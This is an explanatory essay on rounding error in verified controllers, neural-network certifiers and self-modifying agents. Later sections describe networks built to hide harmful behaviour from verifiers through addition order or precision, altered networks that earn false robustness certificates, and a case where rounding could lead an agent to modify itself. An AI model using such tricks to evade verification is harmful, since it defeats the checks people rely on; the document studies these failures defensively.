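An error bound for source code applies to the running program only if the compiler keeps the roundings where the analysis assumed they would be. CompCert, a C compiler verified in Rocq, defines floating-point operations using Flocq, and its correctness theorem guarantees that the machine code gives the results the source specifies. With an ordinary compiler, developers have to either switch off optimisations that reorder or fuse operations, or use a bound that covers them, such as the dot-product bound above.

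### Stability proofs with room to spare

A Lyapunov function is a quantity, such as the energy of a pendulum with friction, that falls at every step and so proves that a system settles down. If we shrink the rotation from the VeriPhy section by 1%, each step replaces (x, y) with (0.792x − 0.594y, 0.594x + 0.792y), and the squared distance from the origin, x² + y², is a Lyapunov function.

With 32-bit floats, each term in these sums is rounded at most three times: in the stored constant, in the product and in the sum. These roundings together move the new point by at most about 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ times the old distance. The exact step shortens the distance by 1%, so the rounded step still shortens it by more than 0.9999%. The proof therefore holds for the program however long it runs, even though separate interval bounds on x and y would grow without limit.

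The rounding error was constant in the fixed-point loop that got stuck at 4 units. Here the error shrinks with the state, so the point keeps approaching the origin until it is about 10⁻⁴³ away, where the term d starts to matter.

The 1% shrinkage is the safety margin. If each step shortened the distance by only one part in ten million, the error bound would be larger than the shrinkage and the argument would fail. Researchers who translated Feron's published stability proof to floating point had a similar problem. They succeeded for the controller alone, but the proof for the controller together with the system it controls left too little margin for rounding error. Better error analysis can't always fix this, so the real-number proof itself may need a larger margin.

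### A robot that cannot reverse

A correct safety proof can leave no margin for rounding error, even for a very simple system. In *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels*, Teuber, Lohar and Beckert (2025) consider a robot at distance p from a wall. The robot can move only towards the wall, and it chooses a speed v at least every T seconds. The control envelope permits any speed from 0 to Vmax with Tv ≤ p, so the robot can't hit the wall before its next decision. This envelope is provably safe over the real numbers.

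Suppose the motor's speed can differ from the commanded speed by up to δ. At p = 0 the envelope permits only v = 0, so any positive error drives the robot into the wall. Braking earlier doesn't solve the problem, because the robot can't back up. If it commands a speed of 0 from a metre away but the motor creeps forward at 0.1 mm/s, it reaches the wall in less than three hours. VeriPhy's proof rules this out only by assuming that the motors carry out commands.

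The solution is to let the robot reverse and to require p − T(v + δ) ≥ 0. At the wall, it must then command a speed of −δ or less, so even the worst error doesn't move it forward.

### A game between controller and perturbation

Teuber and colleagues describe this problem as a game, using an extension of the logic behind KeYmaera X. By convention, the players are called Demon and Angel, but here Demon is the controller and Angel causes the errors. Each round has three steps:

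1. Angel may change the sensor reading, within a given limit.
2. Demon chooses an action that the envelope permits for that reading.
3. Angel may change the action, within a given limit, and then decides how the environment behaves, for example how long the cycle lasts.

The envelope is robust if Demon has a strategy that keeps the system safe for any number of rounds, whatever Angel does. Ordinary safety means that every permitted action is safe when carried out exactly. Robustness requires only one suitable action in each situation, but that action must remain safe under every error Angel can introduce. If Angel can't introduce errors, robustness means that the controller always has a permitted action.

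The first theorem reduces this endless game to a condition on a single round, using the invariant from the original proof, which every permitted action preserves. The envelope is robust if, for every state that satisfies the invariant and every sensor reading Angel can produce there, Demon has a permitted action that the envelope still permits in the true state however Angel changes it. The original proof then guarantees that the invariant holds in the next round too. The condition contains only real arithmetic with "for all" and "there exists", without differential equations or loops, so Tarski's algorithm can decide it in principle.

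For the robot that can reverse, the difficult position is p = 0. The speed after the error must lie between −Vmax and 0, so the command must lie between −Vmax + δ and −δ. Such a command exists if δ is at most Vmax/2. If the robot also has a wall behind it, at distance W from the first, its possible positions at the end of a cycle span a range of 2δT because of the error. That range must fit between the walls, so δT must also be at most W/2.

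The second theorem replaces "Demon has a permitted action" with the action that a particular controller computes. If the resulting condition holds, the system stays safe for ever despite the errors. Engineers can use the condition as the specification for a neural network and check it with existing tools that verify networks in real arithmetic.

Checking the envelope first makes sense. If it has no robust action in some state, no controller can pass the second test, and a failed proof wouldn't show whether the problem was in the controller or the envelope. However, the first test can reject a robust envelope, because a counterexample may be a state that satisfies the invariant but the system never reaches.

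### From 32 bits to 17

Teuber and colleagues tried the method on a controller with the formula v = M − 100/(p + 10). With M = 10, the velocity at the wall is exactly 0, and the safety proof over the real numbers succeeds but leaves no room for error. With M = 9.5, the velocity at the wall is −0.5, so the robot backs away.

T was 1, Vmax was 10 and the walls were 100 apart. The distance reading and the speed could each be off by up to 0.25. KeYmaera X proved the controller with M = 9.5 safe with one wall and with two. The margin is barely large enough. If the robot is at the wall and its sensor reads 0.25, the formula gives a speed of −0.256, and the worst speed error raises this to −0.006. The margin also makes the robot stop about 0.53 from the wall, even without errors, instead of getting arbitrarily close.

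Daisy then generated fixed-point code for an FPGA. With 32-bit words throughout, the rounding error was at most 5.37 × 10⁻⁶, less than a forty-thousandth of the 0.25 allowance, and the calculation took 68 clock cycles. Daisy can also choose a separate word length for each variable (mixed-precision tuning). It starts with short words and lengthens them all equally until the error bound meets the limit. It then shortens groups of variables where the limit allows, and keeps the version with the smallest estimated circuit. The tuned code used words of at most 17 bits and took 30 cycles.

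Tuning uses up margin that the motor may need. The speed allowance of 0.25 has to cover both rounding and motor error, but Daisy's limit allowed rounding error to use all of it. If the motor can be off by 0.2, the engineers have to give Daisy a limit of 0.05. The 32-bit version would leave almost the whole allowance for the motor.

### Cruise control and collision avoidance

The larger case studies concern neural networks that control a car or advise a pilot. In the first, the network sets a car's acceleration from its position and speed relative to the car ahead. An earlier project had proved such a network safe over the real numbers, but its envelope had the same flaw as the robot's. It let the car continue as long as braking at full force would still avoid a crash, so in the tightest permitted state even slightly weaker braking would cause a collision. Teuber and colleagues revised the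 envelope and proved it safe and robust. They then verified the network with an error of up to 1.0 in the acceleration.

A second cruise-control network scores three options (full braking, no acceleration and full acceleration) and picks the one with the highest score. When two scores are nearly equal, even a small rounding error can change the choice, so no margin can guarantee that the rounded network makes the same decision as the exact one. The proof instead has to show that every choice the errors could cause is safe. Teuber and colleagues proved this for errors of up to 0.01.

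The last two networks belong to a system that warns pilots when another aircraft comes too close. One is used when the current advice is "do not climb" and the other when it is "do not descend". Both had earlier proofs over the real numbers, and their envelope was robust enough to use unchanged.

| Network | Verification without errors | Verification with errors | Tuning time | Word length before tuning | Total bits saved by tuning | Clock cycles |
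|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, any acceleration | 2.0 min | 9.3 min | 1.5 h | 32 bits | 3.7% | 567 |
| Cruise control, three options | 59 s | 1 min | 2.0 h | 32 bits | 2.1% | 579 |
| "Do not climb" | 18.9 min | 27.5 min | 1.7 h | 42 bits | 6.2% | 655 |
| "Do not descend" | 15.8 min | 19.1 min | 1.8 h | 42 bits | 5.2% | 656 |

Allowing for errors added no significant overhead for the network with three options, but verification took more than four times as long for the first network and 45% longer for "do not climb". Teuber and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the overhead is not significant. The extra time is needed only once, though, and the longest verification finished in under half an hour.

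Mixed precision reduced the latency of the three-option network by only 0.69% and left the other three unchanged. The robot's formula involves only a few operations, so its error at 32 bits was tiny compared with the allowance. The first cruise-control network has over 12,000 parameters and needed words of 31 and 32 bits even with an allowance of 1.0. Its actual errors are probably much smaller than the guaranteed bound, which must cover the case where errors reinforce each other in every layer. But the proof can use only that bound, as with Marché and Ayad's clock. Daisy's limit for this network was the full 1.0, so the proof leaves no margin for an inaccurate engine or brake.

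### Is a guaranteed bound worth the trouble?

Some tuning tools estimate errors by running the program on sample inputs instead of proving a bound. Isychev and Lohar (2025), in *Cost of Soundness in Mixed-Precision Tuning*, tested whether this produces faster code by running seven tools on 100 short programs without loops or branches. Most tools chose between 64-bit and 128-bit floats for each variable. They set the error limits at a half, a fifth and a tenth of the error bound for an all-64-bit version.

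| Tool | How it judges errors | Average speedup, half | Average speedup, fifth | Average speedup, tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daisy | proved bound | 2.5× | 1.2× | 1.2× |
| Daisy with Regina | proved bound | 14.0× | 9.8× | 8.5× |
| POPiX | sampled ranges | 11.0× | 10.0× | 8.1× |
| Precimonious | sampled errors | 5.4× | 5.2× | 5.0× |

Regina divides the inputs into regions and tunes the program separately for each one, so a few difficult inputs don't force high precision everywhere. With its help, Daisy's guaranteed code was about as fast as the best code from sampling, or faster. The tools without guarantees sometimes exceeded the permitted error by up to nine orders of magnitude. (The speedups are large because 128-bit floats run in software. Precimonious's are relative to 80-bit floats, so they aren't directly comparable.)

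So a developer has little reason to give up the guarantee for short, simple programs. Isychev and Lohar left out programs with loops and complex branching, which tools with proved bounds handle poorly.

### Can the sensor margin cover rounding?

The case for rounding is strongest when a program works with measurements. VeriPhy's distance sensor could be off by 3 cm, while storing a distance of about a metre as a 32-bit float changes it by at most 60 nanometres, 500,000 times less. Widening the proof's margin from 3 cm to 3.1 cm would absorb more than 16,000 such rounding errors. Exact arithmetic would save at most that extra millimetre, and the robot would still need the 3 cm margin. Nor would it fix the original envelope of the robot or the cruise control, because the motors and brakes would still be slightly inaccurate.

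Someone still has to prove that the rounding error is small enough, and the proof depends on the number format, the input ranges, the compiler and the running time. A change to any of these may require a new analysis. The Patriot's clock error, for example, was negligible at first but grew to a third of a second as the system kept running. Exact arithmetic has no rounding error to bound, so the prover needs to check only that the numbers stay short enough for the available time and memory. For integers, this is usually a simple range check.

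Sharing a margin also requires coordination. If the software developers use the whole speed allowance of 0.25 for rounding and the motor designers use the same 0.25 for mechanical error, the total error can reach 0.5. The safety proof would then no longer apply, even though each team's calculation was correct.

Some decisions involve no measurement error, such as whether a motion has enough votes, a payment fits the budget or a program has permission to run. A close vote, unlike a close braking decision, has no safe default. For the earlier motion that needed 0.8 and had support of 0.1 and 0.7, a floating-point program with safe guards would return a warning. Treating warnings as "no" would reject this motion, which should pass, while treating them as "yes" might pass another that falls slightly short. Such cases may not be rare, because people often spend a budget down to the last cent or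 gather exactly as many votes as they need.

If every weight is a multiple of 0.1, a floating-point program can also work by testing whether the total is at least 0.75, just as the braking clock could test for 0.95 s. But storing the weights as whole numbers of tenths requires neither a margin nor an error bound.

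## Can exact decision code work with floating-point neural networks?

A car that brakes according to exact arithmetic may still rely on a neural network to detect obstacles, and networks usually run in floating point. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) reports that mainstream machine learning libraries use 32-bit floats by default and that specialised chips may use 16 or 8 bits. Exact code can work with any of these networks if it only checks what the network proposes. Proving properties of the network itself is harder. Developers can run the network in integer arithmetic, or keep it in floating point and bound its rounding error, but so far the proofs cover only small networks.

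### Checking the network's output

Suppose a network proposes a speed as a 32-bit float, and exact code has to compare it with a limit. The code can convert the float to a fraction without losing anything, because every finite float is a dyadic rational (an integer divided by a power of two). The float nearest to 0.1, for example, is exactly 13421773/2²⁷. The code builds the fraction from the sign, exponent and significand stored in the float's bits. All finite 32-bit floats are multiples of 2⁻¹⁴⁹ with magnitude below 2¹²⁸, so a signed 278-bit fixed-point word can hold any of them.

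Infinity and NaN don't correspond to any fraction, so the checker must reject them and use its safe default action. It can recognise them by their exponent bits, which are all ones. It must do this before converting the float to an integer, because C doesn't define the result of converting a NaN or an oversized float, so a range test on the integer would come too late.

Conversion to fixed point can also round an unsafe action to one that looks safe. Suppose the limit is 250 mm/s, the checker works in whole millimetres per second, and the network outputs 250.25. If the checker rounds to the nearest integer, it approves 250 while the motor receives 250.25. Rounding every speed up would prevent this, because the checker would then compare 251 with the limit. Distances to obstacles have to be rounded down instead, and for a steering angle, neither direction may be safe in general. A simpler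 solution is to send the motor the integer that the checker approved. How the action is rounded then doesn't matter, because the robot carries out exactly the action that passed the check.

Checking an output usually takes much less computation than running the network. The network may need millions of operations to choose a speed, but testing v² ≤ 2bd takes three multiplications and a comparison. As with VeriPhy's monitors, developers can retrain or replace the network without changing the safety proof.

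The checker still needs a proof, because exact arithmetic doesn't prevent ordinary programming errors. While developing their exact certifier for image classifiers, Tobler and colleagues found three flaws in the earlier certifier by Leino and colleagues, and only one was due to rounding. Another made the certifier approve any output in which all the scores were equal, although the slightest change can break a tie. The third made it greatly underestimate the sensitivity of networks with certain weights. For one such network, it reported that 98.42% of 10,000 test images were correctly classified and robust. Tobler and colleagues found successful attacks on 8,682 of the images it had certified.

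### Errors that an output check misses

An output check compares an action with a stated condition but does not check the other numbers in that condition. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s². If a network estimates that the nearest obstacle is 100 m away, the braking test is 400 ≤ 1,000, and the car continues. If the network has misclassified an obstacle 30 m away as a shadow, the test should have been 400 ≤ 300, which fails, and the car should have braked.

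A safety proof therefore needs a distance measurement with a known error bound, for example from a laser sensor. The network can still trigger extra braking. If the car brakes whenever either the laser or the network detects an obstacle, it will brake for an obstacle the laser detects even if the network misses it.

Robustness certificates guarantee something about perception, but not that the certified class is correct. Murray reports that an exact-arithmetic certifier approved 83.65% of the clothing images in the test set, while 79.54% of the set was both certified and correctly classified. The certifier therefore approved a wrong class for about 4% of the images. That share was about 10% for the small colour photographs and about 20% for a particle physics task with only two classes.

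### Why not run the network in fractions?

If the proof has to cover the network, dyadic rationals can remove rounding error by representing every result in a simple network exactly, but the numbers get longer at every layer. If the input is 1/2 and each layer multiplies it by a weight of 3/4, the results are 3/8, 9/32 and 27/128. Each layer adds two binary digits because the weight has two digits after the binary point.

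A 32-bit float between 2⁻¹⁷ and 2⁻¹⁶ can have 40 digits after the binary point, so weights of that size can add 40 digits per layer. The table shows how many digits this can produce when the input has 8. In the last column, each layer also multiplies two of its results, roughly as the attention layers of language models do.

| Layers | Digits after the point, multiplying only by weights | Digits after the point, also multiplying results together |
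|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 96 |
| 10 | 408 | 90,032 |
| 20 | 808 | about 92 million |
| 100 | 4,008 | about 10³² |

Exact evaluation is therefore slow but possible for a small network without attention. It is infeasible for a deep network with attention, which also uses exponentials that fractions can only approximate.

### Networks that run in integers

Quantised networks keep their numbers short by rounding at every layer. Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020), in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)*, describe how such a network computes each output of a layer, using integers of, say, 8 bits:

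- It multiplies each input by its integer weight, then adds the products and a constant.
- It shifts the sum right by a fixed number of places, which drops the last digits.
- It replaces a negative result with 0 and a result above the maximum with the maximum.

With inputs 100 and 50, weights 77 and −51, and a constant of 300, the sum is 5,450. Shifting it right by six bits divides it by 64 and drops the remainder, leaving 85.

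The sum itself is exact if the register is long enough. For n products of k-bit numbers, Henzinger and colleagues give a length of 2k + log₂ n + 1 bits. That is about 27 bits for 8-bit numbers and the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit. A 32-bit register is enough for up to 32,768 8-bit inputs. Integer addition is associative, so the processor can add the products in any order and get the same result. Two machines that follow the same rounding rule will produce identical outputs, so a developer can verify the network on one and deploy it on the other. A quantised network that switches back to floats between layers loses this advantage.

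Quantised networks are common because they save time and memory. Henzinger and colleagues cite Tesla's Autopilot Hardware 3.0, designed for 8-bit networks.

The loss of accuracy from quantisation depends on the network, and the worst-case error can be far larger than the typical error. Rounding weights between −1 and 1 to the nearest multiple of 1/128 changes each weight by at most 1/256. In a weighted sum of 784 inputs between 0 and 1, these errors can add up to about 3.1. If they are independent and uniformly distributed, the typical error in the sum is only about 0.06, even when every input is 1. A quantised network may therefore classify test images about as well as the original, even without a useful guarantee for every image.

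Developers can reduce the loss by simulating the rounding during training, as Henzinger and colleagues did for a 6-bit network. Developers usually judge the resulting network by its accuracy on sample inputs, but Harikishan (2024) points out in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Cyber-Physical Systems under Precision Errors* that this provides no guarantee for all possible inputs.

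### How hard is it to verify an integer network?

A property proved of the real-number network may fail for its integer version, so Henzinger and colleagues verified the integer version directly, modelling its arithmetic at the level of bits. Their network for small greyscale images had 52,650 parameters. For each test image, a solver had to either find a nearby image that the network classified differently or prove that none existed. When each pixel could change by one unit, the solver finished within its time limit for all the digits and 87.4% of the clothing images. With changes of up to four units, it finished for 55.7% of the digits and 40.9% of the clothing images. An earlier method finished for at most 1% of the digits at that size and none of the clothing images.

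Rounding makes the solver's task harder. In real arithmetic, the graph of the function that replaces negative numbers with 0 consists of two straight lines, so solvers can use fast methods for linear problems. In integer arithmetic, the graph is a staircase with a flat piece for each possible output, which makes those methods extremely inefficient.

Henzinger and colleagues also proved that verifying quantised networks can be PSPACE-hard. Verifying real-number networks is NP-complete, which most computer scientists believe is easier. A computer can solve any PSPACE problem with a moderate amount of memory. Problems in both classes may take exponentially long to solve, but a computer can quickly check a proposed solution to an NP problem.

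*The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026) shows that the difficulty of verifying an integer network depends on how the problem is stated, so the theorem does not mean that all integer networks are harder to verify. If the network is already quantised, the problem is only NP-complete, because a violation of a property can be shown by giving one input and running the network on it.

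The PSPACE result applies when the question includes the number format and gives its length in binary. Twenty binary digits can then specify numbers up to 1,048,575 bits long, so even writing down one input can take exponentially long. The property must also refer to individual bits. If it consists only of linear inequalities, such as "score A is greater than score B", the problem remains NP-complete.

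The PSPACE result therefore doesn't apply to a finished 8-bit network. Alsmann and colleagues conclude that verifying such a network need not be asymptotically harder than verifying a real-number one. But this compares only worst cases, and in practice the staircase still slows the solvers down. Some other kinds of network are harder in theory too. *Verifying Quantized Graph Neural Networks is PSPACE-complete* (Sälzer, Schwarzentruber and Troquard, 2025) proves this for networks whose inputs are graphs, again with numbers of fixed length.

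Properties of an integer network can be proved without bit-exact verification, by verifying the real-number version and allowing for the difference between the two. Henzinger and colleagues write that verifying the real-number version gives no formal guarantee about the quantised one, but that is true only if the proof ignores this difference. Harikishan's tool, Nexus, first proves that a controlled system is safe when the network's output is off by up to a chosen limit. It then generates fixed-point code whose error stays within that limit. It succeeded for 7 of 12 benchmark controllers with a limit of 0.001 and for 8 with a limit of 0.00001. A smaller limit makes the safety proof easier, but the code may then need more than the 32 bits allowed.

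These controllers are small, and their proofs cover only a limited time. The pendulum-balancing controller has four inputs and ten hidden neurons, and its proof covers one second. The proofs for Teuber and colleagues' fixed-point controllers have no time limit.

Harikishan's input file for the pendulum also contains an error that no choice of arithmetic would prevent. It lists the upper limit on the third variable twice and omits the upper limit on the fourth, so the stated property doesn't include that limit. The fourth variable still stays well within it, according to the ranges the tool computed.

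### False certificates for floating-point networks

Most developers will want to keep the network in floating point. Tobler and colleagues' certifier computes in exact fractions, but its proof assumes that the network runs in real arithmetic. The certifier approves an image for changes of up to size ε only if the winning score leads by more than εL, where L is its bound on how fast that lead can change. This bound is usually much too large, so the required lead might also cover the network's rounding errors.

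Murray tested this by looking for false certificates, where the certifier approves an image but the floating-point network classifies another image within ε differently. He found them for all three networks that Tobler and colleagues had used. With 32-bit floats, they appeared at values of ε from about 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶, while the standard values for these networks are between 0.141 and 0.3. With 16-bit floats, they appeared at values of ε up to about 0.009. Even 64-bit floats produced some, at ε around 10⁻¹⁵.

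These examples disprove the guarantee, but an ordinary user would never notice them, so Murray also searched at the standard values of ε, using real test images. He found no false certificates for the ordinary 32-bit networks. Their rounding errors were tiny, and most images passed the test by a wide margin.

The result changed when he increased the networks' rounding errors by adding large constants inside each network that cancel before the output. In real arithmetic, this has almost no effect on the scores. In 32-bit floating point, neighbouring numbers near one million are 1/16 apart, so adding a large constant rounds away the small differences that decide the class, and subtracting it again doesn't restore them.

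| Images | Certified images that Murray refuted | Share of certified images |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 24 | 0.25% |
| Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | 204 | 2.5% |
| Colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | 370 | 7.9% |

There may be more, because his search could miss some. The altered networks also looked normal in ordinary tests. Accuracy on the digits fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of the 10,000 images. A user who downloads a network from an untrusted source therefore can't rely on a certifier that ignores the network's rounding. An ordinary network's certificates may well hold in practice, but that depends on rounding errors the certifier doesn't check.

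### Adding the network's rounding to the certificate

Using a larger L wouldn't solve the problem. Two inputs can be extremely close together and still produce outputs that differ by a full rounding step, so no L limits how fast the floating-point output changes. Murray instead keeps the real-number L and subtracts two rounding errors. An image passes only if, for every competing class,

lead − εL − E₁ − E₂ > 0

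E₁ bounds the error in the lead for the original image, and is needed because the program has only floating-point scores. In real arithmetic, changing the image by at most ε can reduce the lead by at most εL. E₂ bounds the rounding error for the changed image, and must hold for every image within ε of the original.

Suppose the winning score leads by 2, L is 5 and ε is 0.3. The image passes the real-arithmetic test with 0.5 to spare. If E₁ and E₂ are both 0.1, it also passes the new test, with 0.3 to spare. If both are 0.3, it fails the new test, although its classification may well be robust.

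Murray computes the error bounds layer by layer. Each layer can amplify the errors it receives, by an amount that depends on its weights, and it adds new rounding errors in proportion to the size of its numbers. The certifier also checks that no number can overflow for any image within ε. It rejected all the false certificates he had found and approved nothing for the altered networks at the standard values of ε.

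The table shows the share of test cases it certified for ordinary networks running in 32-bit floats. EMNIST consists of handwritten letters and digits, and HIGGS is the particle physics task.

| Task | Assuming real arithmetic | Worst-case rounding | With measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Fashion MNIST | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |
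| HIGGS | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 86.17% | 85.01% | 85.66% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 77.75% | 74.06% | 76.24% |

The loss is small except for the CIFAR-10 photographs. Rounding errors grow with the size of the input, measured as the length of the vector of pixel values. This length is about 207 times the permitted change ε for the photographs but only 35 times for the 62-class EMNIST images, so the bounds on rounding use up a much larger part of the lead for the photographs. The size of the network doesn't explain the difference, because the 62-class EMNIST network has the same architecture and lost only 1.16 percentage points.

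The last column uses measurements made before deployment. Murray runs the network on the same image in 64-bit floats, measures how far the 32-bit results differ, and adds the error bound for the 64-bit run, which is tiny. Measurements on one image don't give the rounding errors for every nearby image, but they show how large the numbers inside the network actually are, which tightens the bound for nearby images too.

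If the deployed network runs in 64-bit floats, accounting for rounding loses no certificates. Using 64-bit floats may be the simplest solution for a small network that makes safety-critical decisions, provided the processor is fast enough.

Murray's method certified nothing in 16-bit floats. The standard bound on the error of a dot product depends on the product's length times the largest relative error of a single operation, which is 1/2,048 in this format. For 784 pixels, the bound is about 47% of the sum of the products' absolute values. For the 3,072 values of a colour photograph, the length times the relative error is 1.5, and the certifier rejects such a layer because the bound would be useless.

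Other ways of accounting for rounding can lose many more certified images. Murray compared his certifier with ERAN, a public tool that bounds the output of each neuron. For each tool, he measured the share of certified, correctly classified images that stayed certified when the tool allowed for 32-bit rounding. His method with measurements kept at least 98.3% on four of the five image networks and 76.6% on CIFAR-10. ERAN kept 99.6% on MNIST but between 1.3% and 70.0% on the others, even though Murray had modified it to undercount the rounding. ERAN adds an allowance for rounding in every product, and these allowances build up through the network, while Murray's method combines them into one bound per layer.

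### Which network is actually running?

A rounding bound holds only if it covers how the deployed network computes. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, distinguish bounding a network's real-number output from bounding the output a particular machine produces. The hardware, the software library and the number of inputs processed together can all change the order of additions. Parallel processors may also use a different order from one run to the next.

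Interval arithmetic doesn't automatically bound a floating-point program's output, because the program may add numbers in a different order from the interval calculation. An example is the sum 1 + 1 + 10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶ in 64-bit floats. From left to right, every operation is exact, so an interval calculation gives 2 as both bounds. If a machine starts with 10¹⁶ and adds the ones separately, it rounds each of them away and returns 0 after subtracting 10¹⁶. This result is outside the interval, even though the interval contains the real-number result.

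Szász and colleagues built test networks whose behaviour depends on the precision or the order of the additions. Every verifier they tested missed some of this behaviour. A network's supplier can therefore hide harmful behaviour from a verifier that ignores how the machine does the arithmetic. Like Murray's altered networks, the test networks were built deliberately, so they aren't evidence of how often ordinary networks go wrong.

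Murray's bound for dot products answers part of this objection because it holds for any order of addition, although his machine-checked proof assumes one particular order. Details other than the order of addition can still matter. Murray found that TensorFlow, a widely used machine learning library, replaced extremely small 32-bit results with zero, contrary to the rules his proof assumed, so he ran the networks with different software. His paper also extends the theory to cover this behaviour, but that extension isn't machine-checked.

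Manino and colleagues note that file formats for exchanging networks, such as ONNX, leave out too many implementation details for this kind of verification. The few existing studies therefore write the network as a program, usually in C, and verify the program.

Developers can also force every machine to use the same order, but *TAO* (2025) reports that this reduces performance and takes engineering effort. Its system instead accepts results that differ within a tolerance, combining proved rounding bounds with thresholds based on measured errors. This may be enough to settle a dispute about whether a provider ran the right computation, but a safety proof can't rely on the measured thresholds because an unusual input might produce a larger error.

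Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic as an interesting alternative because developers can bound its rounding error, which lets them verify the network that actually runs.

### How far is this from a language model?

The largest network in the benchmark by Manino and colleagues has about 170,000 parameters, and Murray notes that the verifiers tested on it solved few of its cases. Murray's HIGGS network, with five hidden layers of 1,024 neurons, has about 4.2 million weights. A language model with 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, is more than 1,600 times the size of the HIGGS network.

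Layer width is also an obstacle, perhaps a bigger one than the number of parameters. Murray cites recent work that applies the real-arithmetic version of this kind of certificate to networks with billions of parameters. But in his HIGGS experiments, increasing the width from 128 to 1,024 neurons raised the loss from covering rounding from 0.42 to 5.93 percentage points. Measurements recovered about four fifths of that loss.

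Language models also commonly run in 16-bit or shorter formats. For a layer with 4,096 inputs, the length times the relative error is 2 in the 16-bit format that Murray tested and 16 in BFloat16, a 16-bit format with fewer significant digits, so the standard bound is useless in both. Many chips multiply 16-bit numbers but add the products in 32 bits, which would reduce the figure to about 0.0002. Murray regards this as a way to certify networks in such formats but leaves it to future work. The error from rounding each layer's result back to 16 bits would still need a bound.

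Language models also contain operations outside Murray's theory, which covers layers that multiply by fixed weights and then apply a function that causes no rounding, such as replacing negative numbers with 0. He expects that smooth functions and connections that skip layers would each add a term to his bounds. Attention is a bigger change because it multiplies computed values by each other, so how much it amplifies an error depends on the input.

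It is also less clear what to prove for text. A small change to an image's pixels shouldn't alter the class a network assigns to it, but changing a single word can reverse a sentence's meaning, so the output often should change.

An exact checker can check the output of a network of any size, because it doesn't need to analyse the network itself. A language model that acts as an agent usually outputs its action requests as text, such as a request to pay 0.10 dollars. Exact code should read these digits directly from the text, as 1/10 or as 10 cents, because many software libraries convert numbers to 64-bit floats first. That conversion would change the account number 9007199254740993 to 9007199254740992. The checker must also reject text that isn't a valid amount. It can then prove that the payment fits the budget, but it can't prove that the invoice being paid is genuine.

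## What would exact arithmetic settle for an agent that builds its own successor?

A self-modifying agent would have to choose an arithmetic each time it wrote a successor and prove that the choice was safe. With exact arithmetic, rounding errors could not build up from one successor to the next. But exact arithmetic would give the agent no new reason to trust its own proofs, and it would not ensure that the hardware ran the successor correctly.

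### Proof before replacement

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that may rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. The program spends part of its time acting and the rest searching for proofs. Its axioms describe the hardware, the environment, its own initial code and a real-valued utility function that measures the success it can expect from now on. The search can only add an axiom or apply a rule of inference, so no invalid step can enter a proof. Once the program has proved that switching to some new code has higher utility than carrying on, it runs that code, which may replace even the proof searcher. The proof also takes into account any better code that the program might find later if it carried on.

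In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) studied agents that approve building agents very similar to themselves, in a repeating pattern like tiles on a floor. The parent agent must be able to trust its successor without predicting each of its decisions, because a successor it could predict completely would be no smarter than the parent.

### What the proofs assume about the machine

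A Gödel machine's proofs are about bits, so in principle they don't need to be transferred from ideal numbers to the hardware. Schmidhuber gives a sample axiom for a 64-bit register that holds the address of the next instruction. The register goes up by 1 at each step, provided it is below its maximum and the program doesn't jump elsewhere. A proof about unlimited integers would leave out the condition about the maximum. Axioms for a floating-point unit would have to describe how it rounds, and the agent could then reason directly about the rounded results. If the real processor doesn't round as the axioms describe, the proof doesn't apply to it.

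Later work often describes the successor more abstractly. In *Tiling agents in causal graphs*, Soares (2014) represents it as a function that chooses an action for each observation. His first proof assumes that the machine will compute this function with probability 1. He then allows for cosmic rays and other failures by requiring the parent to show that building the successor is worthwhile despite the risk. Suppose the parent expects a utility of 90 without a successor, at least 100 with a working one and 0 with a faulty one. It can then accept a failure probability of up to 10%. If a faulty successor has a utility of −10,000, the limit is about 0.1%.

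Rounding doesn't fit well into this allowance because it isn't random. The controller that adds ten ticks of 0.1 s in 64-bit floating point brakes late every time. If the function in the proof uses real numbers and the machine rounds, the machine's output will differ from the function's for certain observations, which an adversary may be able to supply. The agent should include the rounding in the function and prove that this version is safe. With exact arithmetic, the machine already computes the function in the proof.

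*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) leaves out the details of the hardware, provided it runs the software faithfully. The paper sketches proofs that certain expected-utility maximisers never strictly prefer to modify themselves. For every plan that involves self-modification, there is a plan without it that leads to the same outward behaviour, and for one of the proofs, the paper assumes that both plans have the same expected utility.

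Rounding could break such a tie. Suppose the expected utility of each plan is the sum of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, but the program adds the numbers in a different order for each. In 64-bit floating point, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 is 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) is 0.6. The agent could then choose to modify itself only because of a rounding error. With fractions, both sums are 3/5.

### Errors that add up over generations

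Research on successor proofs does not seem to address number formats as a separate question. The calculations below apply ordinary error analysis to a chain of successors and are not a published result.

Suppose each agent proves only that its successor's commands will stay within δ of its own. These differences can add up, so after n generations the commands may be nδ away from the original agent's. Teuber and colleagues' robot could tolerate a speed error of 0.25. With δ = 0.01, 25 successors can use up this margin, and the next one may be unsafe even though every proof in the chain is correct. With δ = 5.37 × 10⁻⁶, the bound on rounding error for that robot's 32-bit controller, the margin lasts for about 46,500 generations. An agent that replaced itself every second would use it up in 13 hours.

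The agent could halve the allowance each generation, starting with 0.125 and 0.0625, so that the total never reaches 0.25. But every halving requires about one more bit of precision. By the 52nd generation the allowance is 2⁻⁵⁴, half the error that rounding a single number between 1 and 2 to a 64-bit float can cause (2⁻⁵³).

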